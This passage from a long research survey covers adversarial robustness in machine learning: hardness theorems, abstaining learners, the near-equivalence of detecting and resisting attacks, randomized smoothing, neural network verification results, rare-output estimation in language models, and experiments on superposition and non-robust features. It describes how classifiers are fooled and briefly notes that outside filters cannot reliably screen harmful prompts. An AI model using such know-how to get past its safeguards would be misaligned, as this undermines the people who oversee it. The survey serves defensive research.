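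The best argument against such hardness in photographs is a second theorem by Degwekar and colleagues. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, we can use the task to build a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. One-way functions are the basic ingredient of encryption, and people normally have to design them with care. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised to find one in a collection of photographs. They suggest, "perhaps uncharacteristically for cryptographers", that efficient methods exist for natural tasks but nobody has found them yet.

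This is encouraging, but the theorem uses a very strict definition of hardness, as they acknowledge. One efficient attacker has to defeat every classifier that anyone could learn, using the same changes against all of them. Real attackers usually tailor the change to one model by following its gradient. Robust training could be hopeless against tailored attacks without yielding a one-way function. The theorem also counts any polynomial running time as efficient, even one that is far too long in practice.

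Human vision suggests that an efficient robust classifier for photographs exists, but not that an algorithm could learn one from labelled images.

### Making the attacker solve the hard problem

Cryptographers use hard problems to protect the defender. A short key can't protect a long message from an attacker with unlimited computing power, but it can protect the message from attackers whose computing power is limited. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether classifiers could be protected in the same way, so that adversarial examples would still exist but these limited attackers couldn't find them.

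They define this kind of robustness as a game. The defender trains a classifier and draws a fresh input. The attacker, who sees the input and can query the classifier, returns a slightly changed version and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. The classifier is computationally robust if no efficient attacker wins much more often than some base rate.

Garg and colleagues start from any task with a vulnerable classifier and attach a digital signature to every input. A signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker who alters the input also has to forge a new signature. With unlimited time the attacker could try every possible signature, but an efficient attacker has practically no chance.

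The classifier needs the public key, but a learner normally gets only examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a fresh pair of keys for each input and include the public one in the input itself. To stop an attacker from substituting their own key, an error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that replacing it takes a larger change than the threat model allows. A second construction never rejects an input. With two possible labels, efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, although attackers with unlimited computation can reduce the classifier to random guessing.

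This was the first proof that computational hardness can help a classifier, but the method is difficult to transfer to images. A signature shows that nobody has altered an input since a trusted party signed it. If someone puts stickers on a road sign, the camera will still sign its picture of the altered sign. Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classification could benefit. They also cite an earlier theorem that rules out the approach for data whose values are independent of one another, when the threat model limits how many values may change. In that case, efficient attackers can find adversarial examples too. Finding them for current image networks is often trivial, as it was for the panda.

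### Learners that step outside their class

Adversarial training searches a fixed class of models, such as networks of a given design, for the one that does best on attacked training examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that for some classes this approach fails no matter how much data is available, even though another approach succeeds.

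Their result uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. In ordinary learning, if the VC dimension is finite, any classifier in the class that fits enough examples will also do well on new inputs.

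Montasser and colleagues constructed a class of classifiers, with a VC dimension of only 1, for which a learner can't guarantee robustness by picking a classifier from the class. Every classifier in the class has weak spots, in different places for different classifiers. The learner can check for weak spots near its training examples but not near examples it hasn't seen. However many training examples it gets, there is a task for which the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, but the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of picking one that an attacker can fool on more than an eighth of inputs.

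The remedy is to take a majority vote of many classifiers. The learner trains each one on a small subset of the data, and chooses the subsets so that for every allowed change to every training example, at least five ninths of the classifiers give the right answer. The majority is then right even where some of the classifiers are wrong. Theorists call this improper learning because the combined classifier usually doesn't belong to the original class. Montasser and colleagues proved that it works for every class with a finite VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make.

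The method may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the VC dimension, although for linear classifiers the number grows roughly with the square of that dimension. It also assumes a subroutine that finds a classifier with no errors under attack on each small subset of the data, and nobody has an efficient one for neural networks. It is unclear how much the failure of single models matters in practice, because a vote among neural networks is itself a larger neural network. Even so, a model with the lowest possible loss on attacked training data can be the wrong choice, and collecting more data won't necessarily fix that.

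### Learners that may decline to answer

All these results assume that the attacker can make only a fixed set of changes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped that assumption and let the attacker submit any inputs. In return, the learner may decline to answer on some inputs, and it sees the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before choosing which.

Both concessions are necessary. A learner that has to answer everything can't determine the labels of inputs unlike any it has seen. And if it fixes in advance which inputs to decline, an attacker can keep submitting a single input that it gets wrong.

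Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled examples. The attacker may study this classifier before choosing the test batch. Rejectron then searches the same class for a rival that agrees with the classifier on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It declines to classify every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no rival disagrees on more than a small share of the batch.

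The true rule is one of the possible rivals, so when the search stops, the classifier can disagree with it on only a small share of the batch. The classifier answers most ordinary inputs, because the rivals all agree with it on the training examples, which new ordinary inputs resemble.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The true rule must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, and must stay the same between training and testing.
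- The learner needs a subroutine that finds the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on any set of examples.
- The attacker can still cause refusals, since the limit on refusals covers only the inputs that the attacker left alone.
- If even the best classifier in the class errs on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee both an error rate and a refusal rate below about 3.5%.

It also takes a lot of data. Under Goldwasser and colleagues' formula, a class with a VC dimension of 10 needs about 4.6 million training examples, and as many test inputs, to keep both rates at 1%. Halving the rates roughly quadruples these numbers, and no algorithm can avoid that in general. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula requires even more data for them. A 1% error rate on 4.6 million test inputs also means 46,000 errors, which may be acceptable in a spam filter but not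 where a single error could be disastrous.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. Their attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 near-copies, each with one pixel changed very slightly. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides when to decline without looking at the test batch, had an error rate of 76.78%. The simplified algorithm trained a second model to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and kept both errors and unnecessary refusals low. But thousands of near-copies are unusually easy to spot. The experiment shows why seeing the batch helps, but it is only weak evidence about how the method would handle an attacker who sends varied inputs.

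### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Most systems have to judge each input as it arrives. Many researchers hoped that a detector for adversarial examples would be easier to build than a robust classifier, because it only has to flag that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detectors can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as classifiers can, if computing time is unlimited.

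Suppose a detector labels ordinary images correctly and, for any change of size up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. It can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2 without rejecting anything:

1. Run the detector on the attacked image, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that one.

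The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the attacked one. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 yields a detector for changes of ε. This detector rejects an image whenever some other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label.

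The search in the second step is far too slow for a real network, so the theorem doesn't produce a practical classifier. It is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One was reported to handle changes to MNIST digits that were larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have swapped one digit for another.

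These detectors could still be defended if a slow classifier can be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but thinks it unlikely. The poor results of adversarial training on new images suggest a shortage of data more than of computing time, and the conversion adds no data. The data requirement of Schmidt and colleagues therefore applies to detectors too, once the size of the perturbation is adjusted.

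Results on certified robustness, where the figures are proven, also support the theorem. The best certified classifier that Tramèr considered had 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. A certified detector had 37% at 8/255, which is almost exactly the theorem's factor of two.

Neither Rejectron nor the signature scheme contradicts the theorem. Rejectron decides what to decline after seeing the whole batch, whereas the theorem covers detectors fixed in advance. The theorem also counts every harmful perturbation that exists, including forged signatures that no real attacker could produce. Finally, it assumes a distance measure under which two small changes combined are never larger than the sum of their sizes, so it does not cover stickers and other patches as researchers usually measure them.

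Prompts for language models have no agreed measure of distance either. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient filter outside the model can in general separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

To get past these limits, a breakthrough would have to provide either an efficient way to learn the signals that remain after an attacker erases the easy ones, or a change to the task that gives the defender an advantage real attackers can't remove.

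## Guarantees for particular trained models: what can be proved today

For a given trained network and image, a developer can try to prove that no change to the image up to a stated size would alter the network's classification. Researchers call this guarantee certified robustness. They measure it by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds.

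Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so no future attack within the threat model can push the model's accuracy below it. Surviving known attacks is weaker evidence of robustness, because a new attack may do better.

A certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. A network that answered "cat" to everything would have a perfect certificate for every image. Researchers can check answers on test images against the known labels, but a new image has no known label.

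### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers come with certificates. Other researchers had proposed the method earlier, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest guarantee it can give. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (the noise level).
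2. Run the original classifier on each copy and take the most common answer.
3. Use the votes to find a lower bound *p* on the probability that the original classifier gives this answer on a fresh noisy copy.
4. Convert *p* into a radius within which the winning answer can't change:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile, as in the sphere theorem, and *R* is a Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The formula is for the worst case, in which all the other votes go to a single rival.

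Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99. The quantile of 0.99 is 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. When an attacker shifts the image, all the noisy copies shift with it by the same amount. The method assumes nothing about the original classifier, so the proof has to cover the classifier whose majority vote would change after the smallest shift. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction, with all of its wrong answers on the far side. Since 99% of a bell curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, the boundary is 2.33 × 0.5, or about 1.16, from the original image. More than half of the noisy copies stay on the near side until the attacker has shifted the image that far.

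Certificates take a lot of computation because nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so it has to be estimated from many noisy copies of the input. With 100,000 copies, about 99,100 have to agree to give 99.9% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. Even if all 100,000 agree, the certified radius at this noise level is only 1.9, and a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to run 100,000 copies of one ImageNet photograph, so 24 million would take more than seven hours.

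Answering without a certificate is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer on 12% of ordinary images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also deliberately make the vote too close, so that the classifier gives no answer.

### Better denoisers, and the trouble with per-pixel limits

In 2019, the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Larger radii needed more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. At the time, no one had made any other certified defence work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

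Those classifiers had to learn to recognise objects through heavy noise. Later researchers put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, so that the classifier receives a nearly clean picture. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are very good denoisers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows a 2023 design that combines a ready-made diffusion model with a classifier that gets 88.6% of clean images right.

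FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that DensePure, a diffusion-based system from 2022, had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 77.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5, with 84% clean accuracy. (The essay prints the radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, which is probably a slip.) On these figures, DensePure's certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 was higher than the 2019 classifier's at 0.5.

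Diffusion denoisers were still the standard choice in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). They can remove too much or too little noise, which gives the classifier images slightly unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to handle these errors and reported the best certified accuracy yet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for changes measured by Euclidean distance.

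The 2019 formula still provides the guarantee, and the radii grew because better denoisers and classifiers raised *p*. Cohen and colleagues had presented smoothing as a way to reduce robust classification to ordinary learning under noise, and the later results support that view.

The guarantee is much weaker when the threat model limits the change to each pixel value, as the usual 8/255 limit does. Changing all *d* values of an image by ε moves it a Euclidean distance of ε√*d*. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 allows all of them to change by only a third of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, which is less than an ordinary image file can record. Covering every change within 8/255 takes a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, that would require a noise level of at least 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

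Cohen and colleagues proved that no formula using the votes alone can guarantee a radius larger than *R*, because for any longer change, some classifier would produce the same votes and still give a different answer after the change. They suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other measures of size. They also noted that larger images tolerate more noise, since neighbouring pixels mostly show the same thing and averaging them cancels some of the noise. But certified accuracy fell to 12% at a radius of 3, so a radius of 12.2 was far out of reach.

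### Following all allowed inputs through a network

Verification tools can handle per-pixel limits directly by working out what a network does with all allowed inputs at once. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

The simplest kind of bound propagation, which records only the lowest and highest value of each unit, can fail to prove a true bound even for a tiny network. In one such network, the input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one ReLU receives *x*, another receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. The sum never exceeds 1, because the two outputs are never both positive. But each ReLU can reach 1 on its own, so the method gives the sum an upper bound of 2 and can't prove that it stays below 1.5.

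There are two ways to recover what the simple bounds lost:

- **Use sloping bounds.** The first unit never exceeds (1 + *x*)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − *x*)/2. These add up to 1, which proves the property.
- **Split the problem.** If *x* is positive, the second unit is zero, and if *x* is negative, the first one is. The sum is at most 1 in each case.

Sloping bounds are a relaxation, so they may allow outputs the network can't produce. In a large network this slack builds up from layer to layer, and the bounds can become too loose to prove a property that is true. Splitting removes the slack, and a tool that keeps splitting wherever the bounds are too loose (branch and bound) will eventually prove or disprove the property. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a million billion cases.

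The best tools combine the two, and an annual competition compares them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a property and a time limit. The tool has to prove that the property holds for all the allowed inputs or find one that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

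Proofs were harder to find than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, ran a standard attack and then propagated bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

The 94% is not a success rate for neural networks in general. Almost a third of the problems concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. A set of problems also enters the main track only if at least half of the participants vote for it. On the other hand, the organisers of some sets removed the easy cases first.

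The tools also make mistakes. The competition recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many tools also don't account for rounding in computer arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that other software can check.

Most of the networks are small by current standards. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which appears in only 18 problems. Two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters because their designers cut them down to make verification feasible. The transformers classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the competition tests them at 1/255. Some language models now have a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as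 many as the larger transformer.

Certified accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 limit is still low. Ladner and colleagues include networks trained specifically to be easy to certify, which they describe as state of the art:

| Data set and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
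| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the most robust model in Bunzel's collection has 75.28% accuracy under known attacks, more than twice the certified figure. The verifier left only 1.34% of images undecided, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the network and its training, and a faster verifier would barely raise the certified figure.

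At 2/255, the verifier matters more. The wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%, and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%, so the proofs don't show which is more robust.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer who can't prove that a model never fails might still estimate how often it does, even if failures are too rare to turn up in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on small language models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random text of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words, and chose outputs that occurred between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They measured these rates by running each model on 4.3 billion samples of each kind of text, but limited the estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

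One approach, importance sampling, draws more of the texts likely to produce the rare output, then gives them less weight to compensate. A text made 1,000 times as likely to be drawn counts for a thousandth as much. This works only if the method finds some texts that produce the output, so it is at least as hard as finding an attack.

The other approach uses the model's internal activity. The main version records the activity just before the output for each sampled text and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It then combines every first part with every second part, so the 65,536 texts yield 4.3 billion artificial records. The estimate is the share of these records that would produce the rare output, and it can be above zero even if none of the sampled texts produces that output.

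Wu and Hilton give an example where only the second kind of reasoning would help. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Nobody can practically find an input that gives a particular code, but we can easily estimate the probability of getting that code if we treat the codes as random.

On the small models, both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They also found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs. Recombining internal records tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

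Their own method reaches the rare output in stages. If a tenth of the cases pass each of nine stages, the overall probability is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method's tendency to overestimate became an advantage. The new method's estimates are not guaranteed, because they depend on how well a fitted curve describes the model's internal activity.

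Even an accurate estimate would give limited protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to include every input a model might receive. But their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words), so each particular sequence of 30 random tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. To rule out even one harmful prompt of that length, the estimate would have to be below that number, and the experiments went no lower than 10⁻⁹.

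Training a model to lower the estimate may be the more valuable use. This is essentially adversarial training when the estimate comes from importance sampling, but training on estimates from internal activity might reduce failures that no attack has found yet.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Both proofs and estimates need a formally stated property, which people can supply for some systems. For example, VNN-COMP includes networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can specify in numbers what the advice should be in a given situation.

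No formula exists for "a person would still call this a cat". A norm bound is only a substitute, and a rotated photograph of a cat can fall outside it. An exact formula would itself be a robust classifier, though perhaps a very slow one, so writing it would already solve most of the problem.

Partial specifications can come closer to what people mean. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, the task is to determine whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves. Camera movement is a more natural change than pixel noise, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

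Text is harder still, because sentences with the same meaning can have no words in common. For the competition's text problems, the designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A separate network turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

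It's doubtful that such a box represents "same meaning" well. It can leave out rephrasings that nobody generated, or include points that correspond to a sentence with a different meaning or to no sentence at all. The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it guarantees nothing about the network that produced them.

Another option is to use a model to define the property. Wu and Hilton suggest formalising "this program writes buggy code" as "GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs". This definition is formal because a computer can evaluate it. But any proof would be about GPT-4's answer, so code with bugs that GPT-4 missed would count as free of bugs. "This text is harmful" is hard to formalise for the same reason. This is one reason developers of language-model systems often have no exact security goal for the model and instead seek guarantees for the software around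 it.

To settle the question by proof, researchers would need a breakthrough that provides both a way to prove guarantees for large, accurate models and a formal property that agrees with human judgement even on inputs an attacker has chosen.

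## Experiments on why networks are vulnerable

Certificates don't explain why ordinary training produces networks that are so easy to attack. Someone who knew the cause could try to remove it, and the resulting defence might not depend on guessing the attack in advance.

Researchers have proposed that networks are vulnerable because they rely on real patterns in the data that people don't notice, because they store so many features in so little space that the features interfere with each other, or because they confidently assign far too many inputs to each class. The best test of each explanation is to change only the supposed cause and see whether robustness changes. This has proved difficult outside very small networks.

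### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks work by manipulating real evidence about the correct label. They defined a feature as any function of the image that correlates with the correct label. A feature is non-robust if an allowed perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. On this view, the pattern that made the network label the panda a "gibbon" worked because similar patterns occur more often in photographs of gibbons.

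Their main experiment trains a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a class at random and perturb the image slightly until the network chooses that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the chosen class, so that a picture of a dog may now have the label "truck".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

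Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The second network classified 62.0% of untouched test photographs correctly, although its training labels look random to a person and chance is 10%. In a harder version, every training image gets the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned from what these images show would get nearly every test photograph wrong, but the new network got 33.4% right. It must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contain patterns that also predict the labels of untouched photographs.

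Nakkiran replied in 2019 that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, networks trained on images with such perturbations had accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8% on unmodified images, about the same as guessing. These perturbations contain almost no useful information about the classes and work only because of quirks in one network.

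To find out how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the copies' answers, it has probably altered features that they all learned from the data. If the copies hardly react, it is a bug. When perturbations were limited to 1/255, the copies hardly reacted to 64% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network. At the usual limit of 8/255, that share was only 0.2%. Bugs can be exploited with smaller changes, but an attacker who is allowed larger changes mostly manipulates shared features.

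The bugs were also less stable than ordinary adversarial examples. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or colour change, 86% of the bugs went back to the original label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95% of the time.

Bugs are also easier to remove. Sharpness-aware minimization perturbs the network's weights during training, whereas adversarial training perturbs the images. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64% to 28% and raised robust accuracy at that size from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3/255, compared with 13/255 after adversarial training, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was still below 1%.

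The most serious difficulty for this explanation is that a defence based on it failed against larger perturbations. If fragile patterns in the data cause the weakness, a data set without them should produce robust networks. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build such a data set. They altered a training image until the robust network's internal activity matched its activity for a second image, then gave the altered image the second image's label. The result should contain only features that the robust network uses. In the replication, ordinary training on such a data set gave 42.2% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, it gave 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

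*Adversarial Examples are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as evidence that robust features are not enough to make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that robust features are partly made up of fragile ones. A dog's outline, for instance, might consist of many small local patterns, and a network can learn to rely on those without using the whole outline. Most successful attacks on the new network at 8/255 still worked through shared features, so the network had apparently found fragile patterns again in data that was supposed to contain none.

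This saves the explanation but makes it less useful to a defender. If no data set can force a network to use robust features, the weakness depends on how the network processes images as well as on what the images contain. The test for bugs also has a gap, because all the copies have the same design, and a flaw caused by the design would look like a feature of the data. The 62.0% result avoids this problem, since a pure design flaw wouldn't help classify ordinary photographs, and it remains the best evidence that non-robust features exist. Defenders still seem to lack a way to choose the features that a network uses, which adversarial training does only indirectly and only for the perturbations in its threat model.

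### Too many features in too little room

The second explanation comes from research on the inner workings of networks, where many researchers think that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its units' activity. A layer with 400 units has room for only 400 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can store thousands by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested that it might make networks vulnerable.

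Let **h** be the activity of the layer, *aᵢ* the strength of feature *i* and **v***ᵢ* its direction, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The network reads feature *j* by taking the inner product of **v***ⱼ* and **h**, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results:

$$\mathbf{v}_j\cdot\mathbf{h} \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

The first term is the true strength of the feature. The sum is interference from all the other features, and it vanishes if their directions are at right angles to **v***ⱼ*, because the inner products are then zero.

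Suppose a feature overlaps with 400 others by 0.05 each, some positively and some negatively. If an ordinary image contains five of them at full strength, they add at most 0.25 to the network's reading of the feature, and the network can learn to ignore readings that low. An attacker instead adds all 400 at a strength of 0.05, each with the sign that raises the reading. The interference is then 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, so the network reads the feature as fully present in an image that doesn't contain it. This is the same arithmetic as in the panda example, with features in place of pixels. Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that a mixture of so many faint, unrelated features would look like noise, as adversarial perturbations usually do.

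Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarer in the data, so they could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. Across 30 networks, an attack of a fixed relative size generally did more damage when there was more superposition, except for a dip in damage where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They then tested whether making networks more robust would reduce superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit, and in the networks they compared, average interference between features was about twice as high without it.

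In full-size networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only one of these two directions, because nobody knows how to change superposition there directly. They took versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with adversarial training of different strengths. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. An obvious alternative is that robust networks have simpler activity in general, though they could think of no other explanation. The paper's title claims considerably more than this experiment supports, but in the text they write only that superposition is a major factor and may not be the only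 one.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the correct answer can be recalculated after every attack. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If **W***ₑ* is the matrix that maps the input into this layer, and **w***ⱼ* and **w***ₖ* are the directions for the correct class and the attacker's target, the most effective perturbation is

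$$\boldsymbol{\delta} \propto \mathbf{W}_e^{\top}(\mathbf{w}_k-\mathbf{w}_j)$$

Each piece of evidence changes in proportion to its overlap with the direction from the correct class to the target class, even if it concerns neither class. A standard gradient attack found perturbations that closely matched this prediction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions score about 0).

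The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network is linear and a gradient attack on it has to follow something close to this formula with or without superposition. The experiments that varied superposition are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily.

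The way networks arrange classes could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. When the pieces of evidence were independent, each training run arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred to another network. The share rose to 33% when classes appeared together in pairs, and to 98% when neighbouring classes in a ring tended to appear together, which fixed the whole arrangement.

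The results for real images are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final classification step. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between those classes. When the layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the other classes' scores was 0.89. With 10 dimensions, it was 0.16. But these correlations come from successful attacks, so the network could still be fooled after most of the interference in that layer had gone. Interference in earlier layers might be responsible, but it would be much harder to measure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

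The result that fits worst with the superposition account is in Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If superposition causes the weakness, adversarial training should always reduce it. To check, they used sparse autoencoders to estimate each feature's share *pᵢ* of a layer's total activity, then calculated an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

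Four features with equal shares of the activity count as 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing *F* by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on tasks with two classes, at most doubling it, and reduced it by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deep layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. A network can therefore become more robust while superposition, by this measure, increases.

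Bereska and colleagues warn that the count depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is useful mainly for comparisons. It also doesn't measure how the features overlap, which may be what matters. Gorton and Lewis noticed that their adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, and they suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others. That is plausible, but it replaces a clear prediction (robust networks have less superposition) with one that nobody can yet check in a large network.

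The two versions of the idea would lead to different defences. If the amount of superposition matters, making a network more robust means losing capacity, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. Gorton and Lewis think this loss would be unavoidable. If the arrangement of features matters, a designer might keep them all and place them so that their overlaps can't add up in an attacker's favour.

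### Classes that fill almost all of image space

Salvatore and colleagues start from the inputs that a network accepts. They define its perceptual manifold for a class, "cat" for example, as all the images to which it gives a probability above 90% of being a cat. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat", and stop once it passes 90%. They repeat this with fresh noise and measure how many directions the resulting images vary in:

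$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

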